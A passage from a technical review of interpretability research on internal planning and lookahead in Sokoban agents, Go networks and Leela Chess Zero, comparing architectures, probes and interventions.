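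The choice of levels probably explains this. In the handmade levels, the boxes need the same pushes whichever path the agent takes, so nothing else in the plan conflicts with the new path. In an ordinary level, the agent has to walk to wherever the next push requires. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried a simple level with two equally good paths, and there changing the agent directions did determine which path the agent took. They concluded that the agent relies mainly on its box plan and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. Box directions are therefore the better measure for comparing networks.

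AI systems have since repeated part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms internal plans. Du and Chung withheld the original results and blocked web access. They divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. The agents did best on the probing results and less well on the interventions, and they missed the finding that the network extends plans both forward from boxes and backward from targets. The repetition isn't fully independent, because Chung is also an author of the original paper and the AI models may have seen it in training. But two other research systems using the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, so remembering the paper was probably not enough to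 recover most of them.

A probe may find nothing because it tests for the wrong kind of plan. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3), the same shape as their Sokoban network, on Mini PacMan, in which ghosts chase the agent through a maze. Using the Sokoban definition of a plan, they probed for the agent's directions over the rest of the episode and found little sign of them. But they could read from the network which squares the agent would step off within the next 16 moves. The network seemed to plan only as far as its next goal, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible.

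### One layer run nine times, or nine layers run once

Bush and colleagues repeated the probes, the thinking steps and the interventions on a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1).

In DRC(1,9), the single layer again held both box and agent directions for each square. The probe scores rose over the 45 ticks of five thinking steps. Interventions redirected the agent very reliably and boxes somewhat less reliably. One recurrent layer, with about 149,000 parameters, is therefore enough to form a plan that guides the agent. But the thinking steps raised this agent's solve rate by only 0.8%. If it was tested on 1,000 medium levels, as DRC(3,3) was, that is a gain of eight levels, which could be chance.

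With extra ticks, DRC(1,9)'s probe score rose but its solve rate barely did, apparently because the agent used the ticks to settle on a plan. The probe's labels come from the agent's own later behaviour, so the score rises as the agent settles on a plan, whether or not that plan solves the level.

In DRC(9,1), probes found box directions reliably only in layers 6, 7 and 8, and agent directions only in layers 8 and 9. The lower layers may prepare information about the board, or store the plan in a form that these probes can't read. Interventions on a box's route worked best at layer 6, even though the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network alters its box plan only at layer 6, and that later layers work out how the agent must walk to carry it out. Consistent with this, interventions on the agent's path became more successful in the later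 layers. However, they had to make the probe vectors four times as long to get these effects, so the success rates aren't comparable with those of DRC(3,3).

If only layer 6 alters the box plan, DRC(9,1) can revise it only once per move, while DRC(1,9) can revise its plan nine times. Bush and colleagues found that DRC(9,1) took more moves to form a plan than either of the other agents. Yet it solved more levels than DRC(1,9) and gained more from thinking steps. Its separate layers seem to have made each revision more useful, which more than made up for having fewer revisions.

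### One layer run once

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) for 2 billion steps and fitted a box-direction probe, which reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe predicted the next few box moves well but was worse at distant moves than the probe on DRC(3,3). A network can therefore form some kind of plan without the nine layer applications per move that DRC(3,3) uses.

Thinking steps made the plan longer and more accurate. They also made the agent less hasty, so it placed its first three boxes later and its fourth sooner. Both agents also learned to gain such time by walking in circles early in a level. But the extra time didn't help DRC(1,1) with longer solutions. The levels that DRC(3,3) solved only after more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions, while for DRC(1,1) the average solution length stayed the same however many thinking steps a level took.

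Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of DRC(1,1) to its having fewer parameters and doing less computation per move. Thinking steps add computation but no parameters, and they did not change the solution length, which suggests that computation was not the main limit. As with DRC(1,9), the agent may have lacked distinct layers or room to store a long plan. Unstable training for this shape could also be responsible. The evidence for a plan in DRC(1,1) comes only from probes, without the interventions that showed DRC(3,3) using its plan.

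### Networks without memory between moves

A ResNet can't use thinking steps, because it repeats the same computation whenever it sees the same position. Simply running its layers again wouldn't work either, because each layer has learned to process the output of the one before it. The network must compute its plan within one forward pass and start from scratch on the next move.

Both teams nevertheless found plans in ResNets. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with nine blocks of three convolutional layers each. A probe that read all the layers at once predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3). Scores for single layers rose through the first four layers but reached at most 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. As expected, the plan did not improve from one move to the next.

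The ResNet's plans also extended far ahead. The probe predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps in advance, compared with more than 90% for DRC(3,3). But after 2 billion training steps, the ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels, while DRC(3,3) solved 76.6%. Since the probes could decode both networks' plans about equally well, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the ResNet was worse at constructing correct plans.

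Bush and colleagues used a deeper and narrower ResNet, with 24 blocks of two convolutional layers and 32 channels throughout. Their probes' accuracy peaked at about block 10 for box directions and about block 16 for agent directions. The order is the same in DRC(9,1), where box directions appear at layer 6 and agent directions at layer 8. Both networks seem to plan the boxes' moves before the agent's. Bush and colleagues displayed the box plan block by block for four levels, and in two of them the network had a successful plan by block 10.

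Bush and colleagues' interventions, again with vectors four times as long, were very successful at the first block, well before the probes reached their best scores. They suggest that the network forms an initial plan there and refines it afterwards, so an early change persists. A later change has fewer blocks left to spread to neighbouring squares, and the plan it has to alter is nearly finished. In any case, the layer where a probe is most accurate isn't necessarily the layer where the network makes its decision.

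### What can be compared

The table lists the agents from both teams. Its count of serial steps includes only convolutional or recurrent layers, and excludes the encoder and the final fully connected layers.

| Network | Parameters | Serial steps per move | Training steps | Unseen unfiltered levels solved | Medium levels added by thinking steps | Probe result for box directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
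| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | 1.29 million | 9 | 2 billion | 99.3% | 4.7% | F1 86.4%, all layers together |
| DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues | 1.29 million | 9 | 250 million | 97.3% | Some, no exact figure | Plan in every layer |
| DRC(1,1), Taufeeque and colleagues | 0.99 million | 1 | 2 billion | No exact figure | Some, no exact figure | F1 72.3%, short range |
| DRC(1,9), Bush and colleagues | 0.99 million | 9 | 100 million | 84.9% | 0.8% | Plan in its only layer |
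| DRC(9,1), Bush and colleagues | 2.18 million | 9 | 100 million | 94.2% | 5.3% | Plan in layers 6 to 8 |
| ResNet, 9 blocks, Taufeeque and colleagues | 3.07 million | 27 | 2 billion | 97.9% | Not possible | F1 84.5%, all layers together |
| ResNet, 24 blocks, Bush and colleagues | About 1.0 million | 48 | 250 million | No exact figure | Not possible | Best at about block 10 |

(Parameter counts for all the DRC agents follow the version of Taufeeque and colleagues. Those of Bush and colleagues see the board without its outer wall, so their totals differ somewhat. The count for the 24-block ResNet assumes 3×3 convolutions.)

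Differences in training length distort the solve rates most. After 100 million steps, the DRC(3,3) of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels and their ResNet solved 87.8%. Compared with these results, DRC(9,1), at 94.2%, is about as good as DRC(3,3), and DRC(1,9) still comes last, behind even the ResNet, which has no memory. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different training settings and represented the board differently.

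Training also affects the gain from thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that for DRC(3,3) this gain appeared mostly within the first 70 million training steps and later declined slowly on medium levels, perhaps because the agent had learned to decide for itself when to take time. The 5.3% gain for DRC(9,1) was measured early in training and the 4.7% gain for DRC(3,3) at the end, so comparing them doesn't show which shape uses thinking time better. Comparing DRC(9,1) with DRC(1,9) is fairer because Bush and colleagues trained both in the same way for the same number of steps.

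The probe scores are even harder to compare. Taufeeque and colleagues used medium levels for DRC(1,1) and the ResNet, but hard levels for DRC(3,3), where they also left out the first five moves of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The ResNet probe had 1,024 inputs per square and the DRC(3,3) probe had 192, so the ResNet's nearly equal score may be partly due to its larger probe. The gap between two networks can also change with the method of measurement. DRC(1,1) trails DRC(3,3) by 14 percentage points on the main scores, but by 24 (60% against 84%) when the researchers apply the probes during thinking steps.

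Bush and colleagues trained the probes for DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) on 500 episodes, compared with 3,000 for DRC(3,3). They also calculated F1 separately for each of the five answers and averaged the results, while Taufeeque and colleagues pooled all the answers before calculating it, so the two teams' scores can't be compared directly.

### Depth and memory at equal computation

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, removed most of these differences. Their Sokoban agents use ConvLSTM layers like those of a DRC, but run them only once per move. Each layer contains one or more ConvLSTMs side by side, called experts, whose outputs the network adds together. The computation per move is roughly

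W ≈ L · E · C(d),

for L layers and E experts per layer, where the cost C of one expert depends on its number of channels d. They held W about equal and varied the other quantities. One version of each agent kept its state from move to move, and the other started every move afresh. All trained for 50 million steps and played the same 1,000 unfiltered test levels.

| Layers | Small budget, with memory | Small budget, no memory | Large budget, with memory | Large budget, no memory |
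|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 30.5% | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 74.6% | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 88.6% | 93.0% |

(Each figure is for the combination of experts and channels that earned the most reward in training at that depth.)

Agents with memory needed only two to four layers at either budget, while those without it needed eight or sixteen. Even the best agent without memory solved fewer levels than a two-layer agent with memory. Extra width did not help single-layer agents without memory. At the large budget, the best of these had 58 experts with 128 channels each and solved 4.6% of levels.

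This last result appears to conflict with an earlier one. To select the medium levels, Guez and colleagues used a small network that also had one layer and no memory, but it solved around 95% of unfiltered levels. The two networks differ after the recurrent layer. The 2019 network ends in a large fully connected layer that can combine information from any squares on the board. The agents of Anokhin and colleagues reduce the board to averages before choosing a move, so a single recurrent layer has to do more of the computation. Guez and colleagues may also have trained their network for much longer.

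Results from the one-layer agents with memory suggest that DRC(1,9) did poorly more because its layer was narrow than because it had only one, though the code and output stages differ between them. At the small budget, one layer with 128 channels, run once per move, solved 86.0% of levels. DRC(1,9), with 32 channels, nine runs per move and twice as much training, solved 84.9%. At the large budget, a single layer with four experts of 512 channels solved 96.2%.

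Beyond four layers, the agents with memory got worse. This may be partly because, at equal computation, deeper agents have fewer experts or channels in each layer. Deeper agents with memory may also be harder to train, since the training algorithm has to work back through many layers for each of up to 20 moves. Anokhin and colleagues note that the agents without memory kept benefiting from depth, so depth did not prevent training in general, but they don't rule out a problem specific to recurrent agents. Using a ConvLSTM might also favour the agents with memory, because half of its components manage a state. They therefore repeated the comparison with simpler convolutional layers, in which memory added only one connection, and the agents with memory again needed fewer layers.

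Anokhin and colleagues also applied Bush and colleagues' agent-direction probes to large-budget agents with one, two, four and eight layers, all with memory and 256 channels per expert. They set each probe's threshold so that about 93% of the directions it gave were correct, then measured what share of the agent's future path it found. On the first move, the four-layer agent had a more complete plan than the two-layer agent. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and both agents solved almost the same share of levels. The one-layer agent also nearly closed its gap with the eight-layer agent.

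An agent with fewer layers can thus compensate by continuing its plan over several moves, provided that the early moves do no harm. This is often possible in Sokoban, because the agent usually has to walk some way before its first important push. But the probes covered only the 906 levels that all four agents solved, so they left out any level that a shallow agent failed to solve because its plan came too late. Without interventions, the probes also can't show that agents with different numbers of layers rely on their plans to the same extent.

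### A looped network without memory

A network without memory between moves can still vary its number of serial steps. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 0.5 million parameters that runs the same two layers up to 16 times on each position. It stops when another run hardly changes its move probabilities. Its attention layers pass information directly between any two squares, whereas in a DRC without pool-and-inject, information has to cross the board one square at a time.

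After 100 million training steps on unfiltered levels, this looped network solved about twice as many as an 8-million-parameter transformer with 16 separate copies of the same two layers. When trained with only one run per move, it learned almost nothing. It also did better than a DRC(3,3) that kept no memory between moves.

Here the looped network had a higher solve rate than the stack of 16 separate copies, the opposite of what Bush and colleagues found with DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1). The looped block is wider, at 128 channels, and contains two full transformer layers, so it may have had enough capacity to perform every stage of the computation. The 16 separate copies could all hold the same weights, which means they can represent anything the looped network can at its maximum of 16 runs, so their lower solve rate must come from training.

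To look for plans, Rusch and colleagues used a solver to find the shortest solutions to 50,000 levels. They then trained probes to predict the box and direction of a later push in an optimal solution. These labels don't depend on what the agent does, so a higher score means the network has come closer to a correct solution, not just that it has settled on a plan.

| Push to predict | Input only | After 1 run | After 16 runs |
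|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | – | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 16% | 27% | 30% |

Choosing at random among the unblocked pushes scores 42% on the next push, so a single run is only slightly better than that. The probes were also more powerful than linear ones. They read the whole board through their own attention layer and may have done some of the solving, though their low scores on the input alone suggest they couldn't do much of it. Rusch and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would change the agent's moves accordingly.

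The extra runs improved the plan for the near future far more than for the distant future. Even so, in levels it went on to solve, the network used more runs when more pushes remained, averaging about six with one push left and more than ten with 19 left. In levels it failed, the number of runs had no clear relation to the number of pushes left.

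## How many layer applications a long plan needs

The looped network's extra runs on longer levels suggest that longer plans need more serial steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al.) found a reason for this in the weights of DRC(3,3). The agent builds its routes across the board square by square, so a longer route takes more layer applications.

### How DRC(3,3) lays out a route

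Of the 96 channels in the agent's three layers, 20 represent pushing a box in a single direction. If a "right" channel is high on a square, the agent will push a box right from that square. A route of two pushes down and two pushes right appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel. Ten more channels represent the agent's own path in the same way, and 29 mix several directions. The researchers redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases by editing the box channels directly, compared with 82.5% when they had used probes.

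Short-term channels represent pushes up to about ten moves ahead, and long-term channels represent pushes 10 to 50 moves ahead. This lets the agent plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and is then transferred to a short-term channel.

A route starts at the objects on the board. Some of the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolution applies at every square, detect boxes and targets and activate a few squares beside them. Other kernels extend these short pieces. For pushes to the right, one kernel passes activation from each square to its right-hand neighbour, so the route grows forwards from the box. Another passes activation to the left, so a route also grows backwards from the target. In a much simplified form, the value R of a "right" channel at position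 x in a row becomes

R′(x) = tanh(a · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) + s(x)),

where a and b are the weights of the forward and backward kernels. The term s(x) comes from the objects on the board and is positive beside boxes and targets and negative at walls. Further kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. They are weaker than the straight ones, so a route goes straight on until something blocks it.

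The negative values stop a route at a wall. The extension kernels also carry them back along the route and erase it, which lets the agent backtrack. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a 20×20 level where the route growing back from the target reached a junction. The straight branch was initially stronger than the turn, but it ended at a wall. During the sixth move, a negative value began to spread from the wall back towards the junction, where it weakened the straight branch until the turn replaced it. The plan followed the correct route after 28 moves, or about 250 layer applications. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the agent no longer backtracked and its plan went through the wall. A dead end therefore requires layer applications both to extend the route into it and to erase that extension.

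Two possible routes for the same box compete. On each square, the short-term channel for one direction strengthens itself and suppresses the channels for the others, so a slight lead grows until only one direction is active. In a level with two equally good routes, both had appeared by the second tick, and by the sixth the network had settled on one direction to push the box. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

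This mechanism is closer to search than Taufeeque and colleagues thought in 2024, when they found no value attached to individual plans. They now compare the strength of a route's activation to a value and present the agent as an example of a mesa-optimizer. But that strength doesn't reflect how much reward a route would bring. Every step reduces the reward, yet the agent doesn't represent longer routes more weakly. It usually takes the shorter route because that one finishes connecting first. To check this, the researchers started the agent with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long. The agent took the longer route when each was missing two squares, but took the shorter one when the longer was missing three and the shorter two.

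### A corridor in numbers

Suppose a box has to travel 36 squares along a straight corridor to its target. One layer application can extend a route by at most one square, and DRC(3,3) makes three applications per tick and nine per move.

| How the route grows | Layer applications | Ticks | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the box only, one square per application | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| From both ends, one square per application | 18 | 6 | 2 |
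| From both ends, at the speed seen on the 20×20 level | 24 to 33 | 8 to 11 | 3 or 4 |

A straight route of L pushes needs at least L/2 layer applications, which is L/6 ticks or L/18 moves, rounded up. On the 8×8 board the agent trained on, a straight route has at most six pushes, because the agent needs a square behind the box. One tick could be enough for such a route. Long plans on this board come from turns, dead ends and multiple boxes. A DRC(1,1) that built routes the same way would need three moves for the six pushes and 18 for the corridor, which is consistent with the short range of the plans that probes found in DRC(1,1).

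The speed in the last row comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who report that routes on the 20×20 level extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four "steps". These are probably ticks, since the image they refer to shows the fourth tick and they say elsewhere that routes grow by a few squares per tick. If so, each end grows by about two squares per tick, out of a maximum of three. The positions of the channels may explain the difference. The box channels for "up" are only in the first and third layers, and those for "down" only in the first and second, so a vertical route gains a square in two of the three layers. Even two squares per tick may overestimate the speed in a long corridor, because the kernels that read the board cover 9×9 squares and can supply the first few squares of a route all at once.

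During ordinary play, plans grow much more slowly than this. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans gained an average of 2.03 squares per move while the agent walked in circles and 1.37 at comparable times when it did not. These averages cover whole plans, including the squares the agent erases, so they don't show how fast a single route can grow.

Pool-and-inject can carry a signal across a board of any size in one tick, but it loses the signal's position. In the agent's network, four channels mark the next action on the square where the agent stands, and pooling copies this mark to every square in four other channels, from which the output stage reads the move. Editing the pooled channels redirected the agent 99.7% of the time. Pooling works here because there is only one next action, and it doesn't matter where on the board the network stores it. Pooling can't carry a route, because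 a route is a set of particular squares and an average or maximum over the whole board doesn't preserve their positions.

### Larger levels and fading plans

The corridor calculation sets no limit on route length, because a DRC can always run for more ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on larger boards. They first had to replace the agent's output stage, whose 0.8 million parameters fit only one board size, with a 135-parameter version. The replacement reads a likely next action at every square and combines the results. On medium levels, its move matched the original's 77.9% of the time.

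With this change, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10×10 in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that fitted within the original size. The levels came from many collections and differed in difficulty as well as size. The agent solved 14 of the 19 large levels in an easy collection, Sokoban Jr. 1, but none of the 48 large levels in the collection named Sokoban.

The agent was also tested with 2 to 128 thinking steps. For most collections, two to four steps helped a little and adding more did not help further. But the agent solved one large level only with 128 thinking steps, which amount to 1,152 layer applications before the first move. A recurrent network can evidently use far more serial steps than a feedforward network of practical depth could provide. Extra steps can also do harm, as the agent solved another level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or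 more.

To test plans that are long but obvious, the researchers built zig-zag levels of increasing size, in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side through a series of vertical lanes to targets on the right. It solved every size up to 15×15, which has five lanes. From 16×16 on, it failed no matter how many thinking steps it had. It pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route.

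A shortage of serial steps can't explain this failure. Taufeeque and colleagues found a better explanation in a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, where the activations weakened as the route grew, and the route stopped growing after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the kernels that update the network's state by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40. The output stage was unchanged, so the fault had been in the recurrent layers. The original agent would probably also fail on the corridor of 36 squares, because each half of the route has to grow 18 squares.

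A small change to the weights can make such a difference because its effect compounds. Suppose each extension keeps 80% of the activation. After ten squares, 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, is left. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96%, and then 66% is left after ten squares. A factor of 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so the activation would grow until the tanh limited it. The route would no longer fade, but stray activations would grow in the same way, and negative values might not be able to erase a wrong route. The real network behaved much like this. With a factor of 1.4, its plan for a 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack, while activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and at random. (Taufeeque and colleagues also mention 1.4 as a factor with which the agent solved a 40×40 level, so the threshold is unclear.)

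A ConvLSTM could in principle avoid fading by holding numbers unchanged in its cell state, but this agent does little of that. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to the layers' outputs, the agent solved no levels. The agent keeps its plan mainly by recomputing it from these outputs at every layer application, which can lose some of the signal each time.

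Recurrence therefore gives an unlimited horizon only in the number of serial steps. The agent must also preserve its plan through those steps, and how well it does so depends on what it learned. DRC(3,3) trained only on 10×10 boards, so training put little pressure on it to learn kernels that maintain routes over longer distances. Its size and architecture do allow longer routes, since strengthening the existing weights was enough to produce them. Training on larger boards might produce them too, but probably not without limit, because routes faded again on much larger levels even with the stronger kernels. Experiments with recurrent maze solvers test more directly how far a learned procedure keeps working.

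### Ladders in Go

A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, which must be enough for the longest sequence it needs to judge. Ladders in the game of Go are a natural test of this. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group, the defender can only extend it by one stone, and the attacker threatens it again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. The group escapes if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is already in the way. A ladder across the whole board can take about 60 moves, according to xela in the Go forum discussion *How LZ reads out ladders*.

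Leela Zero, a Go program separate from Leela Chess Zero, combines a network with a tree search. Its largest network has 47 million parameters and 40 blocks of two 3×3 convolutions each. Information can travel two points per block, so it can cross the board in nine blocks. Even if the network needed one convolution for each of the 60 moves, its 80 convolutions would be enough. The network was also trained to predict the moves the tree search chose, which could have encouraged it to learn its own search.

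In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du studied how this network reads ladders without tree search. Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. Averaged over log probabilities, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then used activation patching to copy activations from the positions with a breaker into those without. Copying a single channel in the first five blocks (1,805 numbers) produced 79.9% of the difference. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

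In the example Du examined most closely, information about the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the start of the ladder. The network evaluated the ladder almost as soon as this information arrived, too soon to have played out the sequence move by move. The channel also looked nearly the same when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. It seems to detect a stone somewhere along the diagonal, and later layers combine this with the shape at the ladder's start. Some other channels appeared to play the ladder out but did not affect the move. Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics and does not search internally.

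Ladders therefore complicate the link between the length of a sequence and the number of serial steps needed to judge it. The outcome of a simple ladder depends on what lies in its path, so a network can judge 60 forced moves by checking a diagonal. When such a shortcut exists, the minimum number of steps depends on distance rather than the number of moves, because information about the far corner has to arrive before it can affect the move. The shortcut also has limits. The network judged shorter and longer ladders much worse, so Du used only two starting lengths, and suggested that long ladders are rare in the network's training games because players seldom play them out.

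Other Go networks have enough layers to cross the board and still read ladders poorly. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a 20-block network that could carry information 40 points. It learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them, although an earlier 20-block version combined with tree search had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), marks the stones a ladder can capture and the moves that would capture them in its network's input, so the network doesn't have to work out ladders alone.

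In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two networks of ten blocks each, both trained on human games. They froze each network and trained a small added output to predict whether the defender would escape from a ladder. Half of the defenders escaped, and an undecided answer counted as wrong. Accuracy was 59.15% with convolutions only and 80.01% when three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks, which connect any two points directly. Ten convolutional blocks can carry information 20 points, only just enough to cross the board, so information from the far side arrives with almost no layers left to process it. The transformer blocks remove this delay without making the network deeper. The mixed network still got one answer in five wrong, so distance can't have been the only difficulty.

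The forum tests by xela compared seven Leela Zero networks, with 5 to 40 blocks, on four ladder problems. In one where the ladder worked, the probability of the correct first move rose from 28% in the earliest 5-block network to 97% in the 40-block network. When a stone broke the ladder, the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks misjudged it even with the tree search, which stopped following the ladder after a few moves. The 40-block network judged it correctly without following it. This is weak evidence about depth, because the tests used few positions and the deeper networks came later in the project and had more training. Another forum member pointed out that the 40-block network might only have learned that a stone in the far corner favours one side, and suggested moving the stone gradually out of the ladder's path. A third found a position in which a later network missed a broken ladder. The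 program tried the defender's escape only three times in 1.3 million simulated continuations.

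## Lookahead in Leela Chess Zero networks of different sizes

Leela Zero judges ladders with a shortcut, so it isn't an example of lookahead in a two-player game. Leela Chess Zero, a separate chess program usually called Leela, is a better example. Jenner and colleagues found lookahead in one of its networks, which runs 15 layers per move and keeps no memory between moves. Leela's developers have trained networks with under a million to nearly 200 million parameters, which should make chess a good place to test how large a network must be to learn lookahead. The published tests don't yet establish this, partly because of how Jenner and colleagues chose their positions.

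### Training on the output of a search

Leela is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The complete program combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. For any position s, the network outputs a probability P(s,a) for each move a, and an estimate of who will win. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule that guides the search. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

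Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

N(s,a) counts how often the search has followed the move, Q(s,a) is the average result it found after that move, and c grows slowly with the number of visits. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages the result into Q for every move on the path to that position.

Suppose the network gives the knight sacrifice on g6 a probability of 5% and some quiet move 50%. The search mostly follows the quiet move at first. Eventually it tries the sacrifice, follows it to checkmate and scores the mate exactly, as a win. Q for the sacrifice rises, and most later visits go to it. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards the shares of visits, by minimizing

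−Σ_a [N(s,a) / Σ_b N(s,b)] · log P(s,a).

The network thus learns to produce in one forward pass a result that took the search hundreds of forward passes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the search had a budget of 600 positions per move. Lookahead inside the network would bring its output closer to the search result, but so would better heuristics.

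### One token per square

Jenner and colleagues studied a network called T82-768x15x24h, or T82 for short, which learned from searches that an earlier Leela network had guided. The name gives its shape: 768 numbers for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads in each layer. T82 is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the unit that a language model would use for a word or part of one. In each attention head, square i collects information from every square j with a weight

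A_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √32 + b_ij).

Here q_i and k_j are lists of 32 numbers that the head computes from the activations on the two squares, and b_ij comes from an extra component that takes the whole board as input. The softmax makes the weights for each square i add up to 1. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights, and all the heads in the network together have about 1.5 million. After the attention heads, each layer applies a small feedforward network to every square separately, so 15 layers amount to 30 serial steps if one counts attention and the feedforward network as separate steps.

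In a transformer, any square can receive information from any other within a single layer. Leela's older convolutional networks passed information between neighbouring squares and, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), handled ideas involving distant squares poorly. A transformer needs fewer of its layers to move information around the board, which leaves more for working out moves.

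The attention and feedforward weights total about 59 million. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters for the whole network, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same network. The remaining parameters are in the whole-board component, the input stage and the output stages.

T82 originally received the seven preceding positions along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues wanted to alter positions without inventing a matching history, so they trained the network a little further to stop it relying on the earlier positions. The retrained network played as well as the original. Its lookahead therefore does not need memory or a record of the game.

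The network scores a move by combining its final activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store future moves on the squares they involve, so they examined the activations on those squares.

T82 plays strongly even without tree search, choosing its most probable move each turn. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess website Lichess that played this way with a slightly smaller Leela network and reached ratings over 2600. When Sandmann and colleagues ran T82 as a bot, it reached 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid games. Their bot played only against other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random, so the ratings aren't directly comparable.

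### Selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a best line of play for both sides at least three plies long. To remove easy puzzles, they discarded any in which Little Demon 2, a much smaller convolutional Leela network with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player has to find. They also required T82 to give at least 50% to every one of those moves, because when T82 gets a puzzle wrong, it is unclear which of many wrong lines to look for. Little Demon 2 also had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply, which makes the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, met all the conditions.

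The selection raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second plies end on the same square from 47% to 83%. In these puzzles, the player usually sacrifices a piece on that square and the opponent takes it.

Activation patching also required a slightly altered copy of each puzzle. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. Jenner and colleagues kept those that lowered T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% but lowered its log odds in Little Demon 2 by no more than 0.2. They dropped candidates that greatly improved the player's position, since these often just make some other move very good. They then picked the remaining candidate that changed Little Demon 2's output least.

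### Three kinds of evidence

Patching one square at a time showed that the landing square of the third ply has a large effect. In the knight puzzle this is h4, where the rook will give mate. Replacing the activations on the third ply's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The landing square of the first ply and the square that differs between the two copies also had large effects, as one would expect. Jenner and colleagues made a demanding comparison by taking the largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle, and this averaged only 0.55.

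The squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

They then looked for how information from h4 reaches g6, where the network evaluates the knight move. One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one carrying information from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

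Other heads seem to compute the consequences of future moves. Their weights follow the way a piece moves, so a "knight head" connects squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting examples, Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 in total. In puzzles that continue beyond the third ply, they blocked the heads for the piece that moves on that ply from carrying information out of its landing square. They left the connection to its starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not compute its effects. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, made little difference.

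The last kind of evidence is a probe for the third ply. Jenner and colleagues modelled it on the attention head. It starts from the landing square t₁ of the first ply and gives every square y a score

(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c,

where h are the activations after a given layer and U, V and c are values that the researchers fit to examples. A softmax over the 64 squares turns the scores into a prediction of where the third ply lands. The probe reached its best accuracy, 92% against 15% with random weights, on activations from layer 12. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

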